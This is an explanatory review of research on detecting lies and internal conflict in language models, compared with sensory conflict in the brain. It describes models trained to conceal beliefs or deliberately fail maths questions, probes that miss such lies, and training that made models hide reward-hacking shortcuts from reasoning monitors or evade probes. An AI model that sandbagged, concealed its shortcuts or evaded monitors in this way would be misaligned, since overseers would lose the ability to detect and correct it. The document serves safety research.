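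The team therefore trained 13 new model organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours in two Qwen models. One organism believes the user is female but denies having any information about the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English. To create each organism, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and recorded the model's responses to about 2,000 questions. A separate model made small corrections to the responses. The researchers then removed the instructions and trained the original model on the corrected responses, so the behaviour no longer depended on the prompt.

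These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly stated the hidden belief. Since the training responses also included such reasoning, the models could have learned to recite the belief without using it. The researchers checked this with new tasks that required the belief indirectly. For example, they asked a model that believed the user was female to translate "I went to the bakery" into French on the user's behalf. French grammar depends on the speaker's gender, and the model wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form.

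On such tasks, the gender organisms used their hidden belief 60% of the time in the older Qwen model and 78% in the newer one. Even a consistent model wouldn't reach 100%, because some tasks have good answers that don't depend on gender. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These results are better evidence of belief than earlier organisms provided, though they come from only two closely related models.

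The method is unavoidably circular, because researchers must already have some way of detecting a hidden belief to prove that a model holds it. Their test can include only lies that at least one method can expose, so it may leave out those that are hardest to detect.

### Detectors on models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that read activations or output probabilities. They trained each one separately for every model, including every organism. The first, a version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, reads activations while the model answers. The second reads activations at the model's yes-or-no reply to "Did you lie?", whichever reply it gives. The third uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions, put to the model after its answer, to detect whether it lied.

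The researchers first tested 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, by telling them to lie about trivia. They asked each model only questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The detectors tended to do better on more capable models. This suggests that lies may not become harder to detect as models improve, but the result applies only to lies that a prompt requests.

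The next table compares the organisms with the original Qwen models, using median scores. The first two columns give balanced accuracy.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 to 0.75 |
| Probe on "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 to 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 0.62 |

Two of the detectors fell almost to chance on the organisms, partly because of their thresholds. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses, which did not suit questions about hidden behaviour. The probe on the answer had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, but its AUC of 0.75 was well above chance. A better threshold would help, but with that AUC the probe would still miss many lies or raise many false alarms.

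The models trained to lie also lied about different things from the models told to lie, so either the training or the subject of the lies could explain why detection was worse. To separate these explanations, Cooney and colleagues told an ordinary Qwen model to conceal its belief about the user's gender. The probe on the answer and the unrelated questions again did little better than guessing, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether a model is trained or told to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, so training probably caused its decline.

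A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the organisms. Its advantage is partly due to the researchers having selected examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. The first is to support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal", and they conclude that current detectors fall far short of this. The second is to provide one clue among many when researchers investigate a model, which requires less accuracy and allows the detector to respond to things other than lies. The "Did you lie?" probe might be useful for this. But none of the organisms learned to evade a detector, so these results don't show how well the probes would work on a model whose training had rewarded evasion.

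Developers also have reasons to want such monitors before they are fully reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, partly because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already uses monitors that rely on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them dependable enough to be the main defence.

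## Whether a model acts on the conflict it registers

A probe lets people respond to a conflict inside a model. The model might also respond on its own, as people do in the Stroop task, where seeing one mismatched word prepares them for the next. Many image-processing models show a similar pattern. But a model can write that its sources disagree and then recommend what the false source supports, so registering a conflict and acting on it need separate tests.

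### Stroop tasks for models that read images

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) used a Stroop task built for models that take images and text as input. Each image contained two colour words, and the model had to name their ink colours in order. The first word served as the previous trial and the second as the current one. If models adapt to conflict as people do, a mismatched second word should be easier after a mismatched first word than after a matched one.

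Hu tested 13 models and measured the probability that each gave to the correct second colour. In 12, this probability was higher after a mismatched first word. The exception, Qwen2.5 VL 72B, named every colour correctly, and Hu suspects that the task was too easy for it. This is plausible, but a smaller Qwen model also made no errors and still showed the effect. Repetition can't explain the result, though it might in some human experiments, because the two words never shared a colour in either meaning or ink.

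To find the mechanism, Hu used transcoders, which break a network's activations into features that ideally each respond to one kind of content. In InternVL 3.5 4B, a small model, one group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active when both words were mismatched than when only the second was. Hu set these features to zero and repeated the task. The table shows how often the model then got a mismatched second word wrong.

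| First word | Errors with the features | Errors without them |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Mismatched | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Removing the features had little effect when the second word matched its ink. This suggests that they help specifically with conflict, but matched words are a weak control because a model that could no longer name ink colours would still get them right by reading. Hu also found features for the colour red between layers 19 and 33, a range that includes the layers in question, so the removal may have damaged colour naming in general. Testing the model on neutral words, such as "table" in red ink, would help separate these explanations.

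Much of the adaptation also remained after the features were removed. The model still made only about a third as many errors after a mismatched word as after a matched one. The features seem to help the model favour the ink over the word, but they can't be the only reason the first word affects the second.

Hu suggests that the apparent adaptation may partly come from conflict making the task clearer. Suppose the first word is "red" in red ink. The answer "red" is correct whether the task is to name the ink or to read the word. If the ink is green, the correct answer, "green", fits only the ink task. When the model names the second colour, its first answer is in its context and can serve as a worked example. The model could then improve without measuring conflict or increasing control. Hu's instructions were explicit, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Showing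 the models several unambiguous examples before each image would be a good test, because the first word would have little to clarify.

In a larger study, *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 47 models on Stroop tasks, flanker tasks and more realistic variants, such as a photograph of a tennis racket labelled "skateboard". Average accuracy was 85% when the cues matched and 57% when they conflicted. In harder versions, which added a second conflict, it fell from 63% to 30%. Models also tended to favour text, as people do in the Stroop task. When photographs carried labels, 35 of the 47 models were clearly better at answering questions about the label than about the object.

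Larger models handled simple conflicts better. In the harder versions of the classic tasks, small models did no better than guessing, whether or not the cues matched. Larger models scored above chance when the cues matched and below chance when the cues conflicted. A model can't score reliably below chance by guessing, so the misleading cue must have influenced the larger models' answers. People who have to respond very quickly go through a similar stage, in which they tend to follow the misleading cue.

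Wang and colleagues therefore treat a model's size as equivalent to a person's processing time. This comparison is loose, because their models differ in training as well as size, while processing time can vary within one person. They also did not measure how one conflict affects the response to the next. Their results show that conflict interferes with models' answers, but not that models have a control loop like the one conflict-monitoring theory proposes for the brain.

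### Mentioning a contradiction without resolving it

Unlike the Stroop task, a disagreement between documents comes with no rule for settling it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, tested how models handle such disagreements in simulated conversations about health, technical safety, finance and the environment. Each conversation had four turns:

1. The user asks a general question.
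2. The user asks a more specific question.
3. The user asks the model to reconcile the conflicting evidence.
4. The user asks for a recommendation.

At each turn, a search system added five documents to the prompt, and the earlier documents stayed in it. The researchers had inserted misleading material, such as false claims of authority, into 30% of the collection. They placed the misleading documents throughout some conversations and only early or late in others.

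A program counted a model as mentioning the contradiction if its third answer contained certain keywords, including "however". A small language model judged whether the final recommendation was dangerous. Because both measures are crude, two people also labelled 450 pairs of answers. The last column of the table uses their labels to show how many percentage points more often a recommendation was dangerous when the model had mentioned the contradiction than when it had not.

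| Model | Mentioned the contradiction | Mentioned it, not counting "however" | Dangerous recommendation, automated judge | Difference after a mention, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44% | 22% | 55% | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 21% | 67% | −2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 4% | 18% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24% | 11% | 39% | −2.2 |

Every difference in the last column is close to zero. If mentioning a contradiction led to safer advice, the differences would be large and negative. The human sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, especially as people rated few recommendations dangerous. But it gives no reason to treat a mention of the contradiction as a sign that the advice is safe.

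The automated danger rates are much less reliable. Yu and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is how often two raters agree and *p*_e is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 90% of the time and chance alone would produce 80%, κ is 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.5. The κ between the two people was 0.66. Between people and the judge that produced the danger rates in the table, it was only 0.12, and between people and a larger judge, it was 0.38. In one sample, people rated 15% of answers dangerous, the smaller judge 41%, and the larger judge 32%. The automated judges often misclassified discussion of a risk as endorsement of it.

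The small judge also ranked the models differently than people did. So the table can't establish that the models most likely to mention contradictions give the most dangerous advice, although its fourth column suggests this. In the keyword count, "however" accounted for 41% to 68% of the mentions. A model may write "however" without registering any contradiction, especially when the user has just asked it to reconcile the evidence.

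Changing the prompt made models mention contradictions more often, but didn't reliably make their advice safer. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B that it could express uncertainty, mentions rose from 51% to 87%, and the share of recommendations that an automated judge rated dangerous fell from 67% to 35%. The share that people labeled dangerous also fell, from 15% to 8%. With the same permission, Llama-3-8B's mentions rose from 24% to 92%, but the share the automated judge rated dangerous rose from 39% to 47%. In the much larger Qwen2.5-32B, mentions more than doubled, but the share judged dangerous fell only from 94% to 87%.

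Yu and colleagues conclude that the models represent the danger but don't use that information when making recommendations. Their evidence from inside the models is fairly weak. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the third turn predicted whether the final recommendation would be dangerous with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But the probe was most accurate at the first layer, where activations mostly reflect individual words. Because the experiment had only six scenarios, the probe may have learned which scenarios tended to produce dangerous answers.

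The researchers also found that the model's attention to words such as "however" and "conflicting" was two to four times as high when its recommendation was dangerous. This makes it unlikely that the model just lost track of the earlier discussion, but it doesn't explain the bad recommendation. A stronger test would change the activations that represent the contradiction and check whether the advice changed. The four models in the table are small and now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems.

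A model may also discuss a discrepancy in its written reasoning and still keep a belief that a researcher planted, as Ou (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*.

### A word the model did not choose

The brain compares the movements it intended with the sensory signals that follow, and a mismatch can reveal an outside push. A language model could similarly compare the words in its answer with what it was about to write. It would sometimes find a mismatch, because users can write the beginning of the answer themselves and have the model continue from there. Researchers call this user-written text a prefill.

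*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that Lindsey ran at Anthropic in 2025 to test for such a check. A Claude model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models typically answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then tried to make the model accept the word as its own by adding the concept of bread to its earlier activations. To find a vector for the concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

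*v*_bread = *h*_bread − average(*h*_other)

The next step was to add this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model read the original sentence:

*h*_new = *h* + *αv*_bread

where *α* sets the strength of the injection. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often. It sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread, although it had never chosen the word.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Neither injecting an unrelated concept nor injecting the matching concept after the word had appeared produced the same effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it. The results suggest that the model compares the word with activations from before the word appeared.

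Those activations may not represent an intention to say the word. With bread in its activations, the model might interpret the sentence as related to bread, and later judge that "bread" was a reasonable response. It would then be working out what it could have said rather than remembering what it had planned. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between these two explanations.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found clearer evidence of a stored plan in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model. When they asked it to think of a food, it tended to choose the same one each time, which suggests that it settled on a topic before writing. They could then force its answer to begin with "Haggis is" and ask the model whether someone had prefilled the answer.

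As a model reads a prompt, it stores information about each token that its attention blocks can look up later. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored information for "Think of a food" with the information for "Describe haggis". They left the visible text unchanged. The model's report depended on whether its answer matched the stored question:

| Answer | Stored question | Model's report |
|---|---|---|
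| A food the model chose | "Think of a food" | Not prefilled |
| A food the model chose | "Describe haggis" | Prefilled (wrong) |
| Haggis, from a prefill | "Think of a food" | Prefilled |
| Haggis, from a prefill | "Describe haggis" | Not prefilled (wrong) |

The researchers produced false alarms like the one in the second row in all eight subjects they tested, though the timing of the swap mattered in some. They tested the opposite error in the five subjects where the model reliably detected short prefills. The model gave the answer "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99% before the swap, but below 1% in four subjects and 16% in the fifth afterwards.

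The swap worked even when the answer was already complete and the model was about to report on it. The model therefore seems to make this comparison when someone asks about a prefill, not routinely while it writes. The brain's check on movement, by contrast, runs without anyone asking.

The same model also has a more automatic response to text it did not choose, which appears in the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens:

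*H* = −Σ *p*_i log *p*_i

where *p*_i is the probability of token *i*. If one token has a probability of 1, the entropy is zero. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69. Across several models, entropy was three to four times lower when a model was processing its own text than when it was processing other text. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a prefill that departed from the chosen topic raised the entropy of the words that followed.

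This increase seems to depend partly on an internal signal of surprise. G. and Lindsey could raise or lower entropy by changing the activations that represent how unexpected the last token was. But the signal did not affect the model's explicit reports. When they applied only the part of the swap that involved surprise and entropy, the report stayed the same, and the remaining part reproduced the swap's full effect on the report. A prefill can therefore change a model's behaviour through one mechanism while the model's report of the prefill depends on another.

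The surprise signal is closer to the brain's automatic check, because it affects the next prediction without a question prompting it. However, higher entropy only makes the model less certain about what to write next. It does not restore the answer the model had planned, so it is not a correction like the one that helps a person regain their balance.

Recognising a prefill and resisting it are also partly separate in newer models. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preference, for example between independent and blockbuster games. They measured whether the model could identify the text as foreign when asked, and whether it returned to its usual preference. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never misidentified its own text. But in 32%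 to 40% of trials, it either identified the text or resisted it, not both. Across eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08.

### Introspection or a general alarm

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the conflict was between an injected concept and everything else in the model's context. Lindsey told the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last requirement, a model could infer the injection from its own odd answer.

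Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts also did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result. In some failed trials, the concept affected the answer without the model reporting it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

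The best layer for this task was about two thirds of the way through the network. In the "bread" experiment, the best layer was just over halfway, and injecting at the later layer did not work. Lindsey concludes that the model has several narrow mechanisms for detecting mismatches, rather than a single one that monitors all of its activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model may detect only that something is unusual. In the original experiment, every unusual trial was an injection, so a model that detected anything unusual would give the same answers as one that recognised injections. They therefore added trials in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept without directly changing its activations.

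Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced the basic pattern of detecting injections with few false alarms, but they often described the obsessive prompts as injections too. When Singh and colleagues added "input manipulation" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably tell injections from obsessive prompts. Llama tended to choose injection, while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. The researchers could not test the Claude models this way because they had no access to those models' activations.

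This criticism applies less strongly to the "bread" experiment. A general alarm should become more active when a researcher disturbs the model's activations, but injecting the matching concept made the model less likely to disown the word. The effect also depended on which concept Lindsey injected. Still, this shows only that the model used its earlier activations. Introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense also requires a separate representation of the model's internal state.

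Other experiments also suggest that models can register a disturbance without identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which extends Lindsey's test to open models, treats detecting an injection and naming its content as separate abilities. It found some evidence of introspection, but this depended heavily on the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found an especially large prompt effect. A document about introspection reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, although the same information helped a Qwen model.

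A model's answer may also understate what it registers. *Latent Introspection* found that information about an injection appears in the middle layers and weakens in the last ones, before the model produces a word, possibly because training teaches models to deny having unusual internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) observes that the mechanisms for introspection and refusal are in tension in many current models.

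A general alarm could still be useful for security, since it might prompt a check even if the model can't identify the problem. But self-reports at the level Lindsey found would be a poor alarm on their own, because they would miss about 80% of injections even under the best conditions. There were no false alarms in 100 trials, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Since tampering is probably rare, even that rate could make most alarms false.

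### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a conflict visible in the model's written reasoning. During training, the model was calculating the area of a triangle, *S*. It reached the equation −½*S* = −12 and correctly worked out that *S* = 24, but kept writing that the answer was 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", and later wrote jokingly that a demon had possessed it. It then derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing.

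The cause was probably a mistake in the training data. This kind of training rewards a model when its answer matches a stored one, and the stored answer to this problem was 48, which was wrong. Anthropic traced the model's "48" to an internal feature that promotes that number and was already active while the model read the problem. A tool that translates activations into text also produced "the standard answer is 48" from the activations at a token in the problem.

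The conflict resembles the one in the Stroop task. The memorised 48 was available immediately, like the meaning of a colour word, while the model had to calculate 24. The model calculated the right answer several times and wrote that 48 was a mistake, but still gave 48.

This is also a difficult case for lie detection. If the model represented 24 as the correct answer when it wrote 48, its final answer was technically a lie, but its reasoning shows no attempt to mislead anyone. Even if a detector correctly identified this conflict, an investigator would be wrong to treat it as evidence of deception.

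Answer thrashing could warn developers about mistakes in their own data. Anthropic often found it on problems with incorrect stored answers, so searching training records for similar reasoning might reveal other mistakes. The system card doesn't state how often it occurs. Anthropic saw "a number of cases" during training but none in ordinary pilot use, and does not expect it to be common outside training.

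Anthropic also examined features that it associates with emotions. One for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing and, by Anthropic's estimate, in about 0.5% of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The feature was also active in many long pieces of reasoning that expressed no distress, so this figure is not the rate of answer thrashing. A feature for frustration was active in some cases of answer thrashing and in other cases where the model was stuck on a hard problem. Another feature, for embarrassed admissions of mistakes, was active in many of the thrashing transcripts.

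These activations do not establish that the model felt panic or frustration. Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it and the words it promotes. A feature that responds to descriptions of panic would probably be active while a model writes "AAGGH", whether or not the model feels anything. Anthropic also did not show that the panic feature caused the thrashing. The feature could have been responding to distressed language the model had already written.

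In an interview before release, one instance of the model suggested that answer thrashing might be a source of bad experiences, citing the "conflict between what you compute and what you're compelled to do". This is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing can produce a plausible account of suffering without having experienced it. Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn about a model's perspective, and is uncertain whether welfare applies to Claude at all, but considers it possible.

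## Where the comparison between brains and networks fails

Conflict between sight and hearing is a useful warning because the two senses rarely make the same error at the same time. A cataract doesn't cause deafness, and an echo doesn't change where a person sees a barking dog. A language model's cues are often less independent. They may agree on a wrong answer because the model's memory and a retrieved page both come from one mistaken encyclopedia entry, or because an attacker has altered the only document behind two apparently separate reports.

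### Sources that fail together

The variance of the difference between two cues shows what shared error does to a conflict detector. Let each cue be the true value *X* plus an error that averages zero:

*x*₁ = *X* + *e*₁

*x*₂ = *X* + *e*₂

Subtracting one from the other removes *X* and leaves *e*₁ − *e*₂. The variance of this difference is the average of its square, which expands to

average(*e*₁²) + average(*e*₂²) − 2 × average(*e*₁*e*₂)

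The first two terms are the variances of the cues, σ₁² and σ₂². The average product of the errors is ρσ₁σ₂, where the correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. The variance of the difference is therefore

σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

A simple detector divides the gap between the cues by the square root of this variance. The table shows the score that tampering alone would produce if each cue had a noise of 1 and an attacker shifted one or both cues by 3.

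| Correlation of the noise | Normal spread of the gap | Score if one cue shifts | Score if both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.77 | 0.68 | 4.4 | 0 |

A detector that uses only the gap between two cues cannot find an error that moves both equally. But correlated noise makes tampering with one cue easier to detect, because the cues stay close together when neither has been tampered with. If two thermometers hang on the same wall, draughts affect both, so even a small difference between their readings is suspicious.

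In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. A second opinion adds little when errors are this correlated. Averaging two cues that each have a noise of 1 reduces the noise to 0.71 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.94 if the correlation is 0.77.

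This measure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they had in common was not knowing the answers. The human figure also comes from a different study.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem by looking at which wrong answers models chose. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. Random choice would produce 33%, although more agreement than that is likely whenever one wrong option is more tempting than the others. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

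Related models can be almost useless for catching each other's errors. When Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which processes images, and Llama 3.1 70B, which processes only text, were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues note that this fits with the vision model being based on the text model.

Eyes and ears are not perfectly independent either. Scheller and Nardini point out that researchers usually assume the noise in different cues is uncorrelated, but this may not always be true. When people move, for example, the brain has to allow for that movement in judging how fast a sight or sound is travelling. *A model of audio–visual motion integration during active self-movement* considers the possibility that both senses use the same estimate of the person's own movement. If that estimate has a noise of σ_SM, the correlation between the senses is

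ρ = σ_SM² / (σ_A σ_V)

Suppose σ_SM is 2 degrees per second, the total noise in hearing is 5 and the total noise in vision is 4. The correlation is then 2²/(5 × 4), or 0.2. If the brain misjudges how fast the head is turning, it misjudges the speed of a passing car by the same amount through both senses, so the two estimates still agree.

The brain has an advantage in estimating ρ, the correlation between cues, because it has years of experience with the same eyes and ears and can learn how much they normally differ. A model constantly receives new documents and often cannot tell whether they share an origin. A detector needs a good estimate of ρ to avoid frequent false alarms. Suppose it assumes a correlation of 0.77 and raises an alarm at a score of 3, which honest cues should reach only about 0.3% of the time. If the real correlation is 0.2, honest cues will trigger the alarm about 11%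 of the time.

### Sincere error

A lying model's answer differs from what the model represents as true, but if the model represents the false answer as true, there is no difference to detect. The same is true of a person who misremembers something.

People often find out when they are wrong about their surroundings. Someone who misjudges their own motion, for example, soon senses something unexpected. A model that answers from memory gets no such signal unless a developer lets it search for documents or run code and see the result. Harmful values are even harder to detect this way, because they may not contradict any fact. A model could consider it acceptable to mislead customers for their own good without having any false beliefs about the world.

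Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found that probes detected a "liar", a small model whose harmful behaviour conflicted with what it represented as helpful. The probes mostly missed a "fanatic", which behaved almost identically but had no such conflict. The probe scores don't prove that the fanatic believed in what it was doing. Such belief is difficult to verify even in experiments designed to test for it.

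The paper concludes that probes can't detect coherent misalignment, but its mathematical proof covers only a model that misbehaves on inputs selected by a pseudorandom function. The outputs of such a function look random to anyone without its secret key. For example, the function could convert each input into a string of bits, and the model could misbehave whenever the first bit is 1.

Suppose a detector could study the model's behaviour and then predict its misbehaviour on new inputs with clearly better than 50% accuracy. Someone could then test whether an unknown function was pseudorandom or truly random by using the function to simulate such a model, running the detector on it and checking the predictions. The predictions would be more accurate for a pseudorandom function than for a truly random one, where they would be right only half the time because the earlier bits contain no information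 about the new ones. The detector could therefore distinguish the two kinds of function, which cryptographers commonly assume no practical method can do.

This argument applies to a detector with access only to the model's inputs and behaviour. A probe also has access to activations, and the model must compute the secret bit before acting on it. If one activation were high whenever the bit was 1, a probe could recover the bit without the key. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the model's internal computation as a black box, and only conjectures that a network's weights would hide the bit.

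The proof doesn't depend on what the model believes, so it would apply equally to a liar that used the same kind of function. The experiment doesn't test the proof, because its models misbehaved on an ordinary, easily recognised topic. Haralambiev used models with only 4 to 7 billion parameters, and says it is an open question how complex the conditions for misbehaviour become in trained models.

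A detector that mainly finds liars can give a misleading picture of the models that pass. Suppose 100 harmful models include 80 liars and 20 sincere ones, and a probe catches 95% of the liars and 5% of the sincere ones. That leaves 4 liars and 19 sincere models, so the proportion of sincere models among the remaining harmful models rises from 20% to 83%. Running the same probe again would catch very few of the sincere ones.

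### A signal with no reader inside

People correct their balance after an unexpected push and concentrate more after a conflict in the Stroop task, so some part of the brain seems to respond to the conflict signal. A probe can show a researcher that a network contains information about a conflict, but the network may produce the same answer with or without that information.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's activations are just two numbers, *h* = (2, 5). A probe with weights *w* = (0, 1) reads the second number and gets 5. If the next layer has weights *u* = (1, 0), it reads only the first number and gets 2. Changing the second number from 5 to 0 changes the probe's score to 0, but the next layer still gets 2. More generally, adding *a* times *w* to the activations changes the next layer's result by

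*a*(*u* · *w*)

This is zero when the two sets of weights are at right angles, no matter how accurate the probe is. Real networks are much harder to check because many later blocks read the residual stream and combine its contents in complicated ways.

Decoders for brain scans, such as Rohe and Noppeney's, also read signals from outside, so they can't show that the brain uses those signals. The evidence that the brain uses conflict comes from other experiments. In one, patients stopped adjusting to conflict after surgeons destroyed part of their anterior cingulate cortex. The nearest equivalent for a network is to change or remove the signal and see whether the behaviour changes, as Hu did by removing features during a Stroop task.

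The results of such interventions can be hard to interpret. Haralambiev cites research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in which probes could detect this awareness but attempts to control it often failed. The model may not have used the information the probes found, or the researchers may have changed only one of several copies of it, or changed the activations too little to matter. A successful intervention isn't conclusive either, because a large enough change can disrupt behaviour that doesn't normally depend on the signal.

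A network can also recognise something without the usual effect on its behaviour. In Haralambiev's fanatic version of Gemma 3 4B, the features that recognise sensitive content stayed active, but those that normally produce a refusal were suppressed. A monitor that detected the active features could have alerted a person, even though the model didn't act on them.

A probe that reads a conflict signal from outside the network is useful, but training may not preserve that signal. Losing it should lower the model's accuracy if the model needs it to answer correctly, and developers would probably notice. But if the model doesn't use the signal, an update could erase it without affecting any ordinary test, so developers would need to check the probe on known conflicts after every update.

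### Training can hide the problem

Training can also remove a warning sign by penalising it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

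Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run that did not contribute to any production model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model continued to mention shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the drop in the first run.

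Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts could have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

(The totals are approximate, because the 26% refers to suspicious features of solutions rather than confirmed shortcuts.)

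A penalty can have this effect because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores higher. Suppose a model gains 3 points for using a shortcut but loses 5 if its reasoning reveals the shortcut. If the reasoning reveals it 90% of the time, the model loses 1.5 points on average, so avoiding shortcuts is better. At 30%, the model gains 1.5 points on average. Training can then favour silent shortcuts over honest work, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything.

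OpenAI found a similar pattern in 2025. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while one that also read the model's reasoning caught 95%. When researchers penalised another model's reasoning, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning.

These experiments involved written reasoning rather than activations, but a probe could lose its signal in the same way if developers rewarded a model for low probe scores. Haralambiev cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which models deliberately trained to evade probes learned to do so. Developers can reduce this risk by using a detector to monitor a model but not to train it. Google uses the results of its accidental penalty to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

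Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. If developers train ten versions of a model and release the one with the lowest conflict score, they are still selecting for low scores. The chosen version may have fewer conflicts, or its conflicts may be harder to detect.

### Recalibration can hide it too

The brain also reduces conflicts that persist. *Predicting auditory space calibration from recent multisensory experience* explains that the cues people use to locate sounds change throughout life as anatomy and hearing change. Vision is usually more accurate for position, so the brain can use it to correct hearing.

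This correction produces the ventriloquism aftereffect, in which people still hear sounds as shifted after the misleading visual signal has gone. *Quantifying accuracy and precision from continuous response data* describes an experiment in which 57 people saw and heard signals that were always 13.5° apart. Afterwards, when they heard sounds without visual signals, they located them an average of 4.1° further in the direction of the earlier visual signals. No other measure of how well they located sounds changed.

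Their hearing had therefore compensated for about 31% of the mismatch, leaving a gap of 9.4°. If the noise is 2° for the eyes and 8° for the ears, as in the earlier example, the normal spread of the gap is 8.2°. The conflict score would fall from 1.6 to 1.1, although the sights and sounds were still as far apart as before.

Other experiments have found smaller shifts. In *Broad generalisation of the ventriloquism aftereffect across sound frequencies*, the aftereffect was about 12% of the mismatch people perceived, and it extended to sound frequencies they had not heard during exposure. *Shared neural underpinnings of multisensory integration and trial-by-trial perceptual recalibration in humans* found that even a single mismatched pair affected where people located the next sound.

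Recalibration may change the sensory evidence as well as the judgement based on it. After the brain momentarily merges conflicting cues, early sensory areas still hold evidence of the conflict. But *Sensory recalibration integrates information from the immediate and the cumulative past* discusses recordings in which repeated mismatches affected earlier stages of auditory processing than the momentary illusion did. If those stages shift towards the visual cue, less evidence of the original conflict remains.

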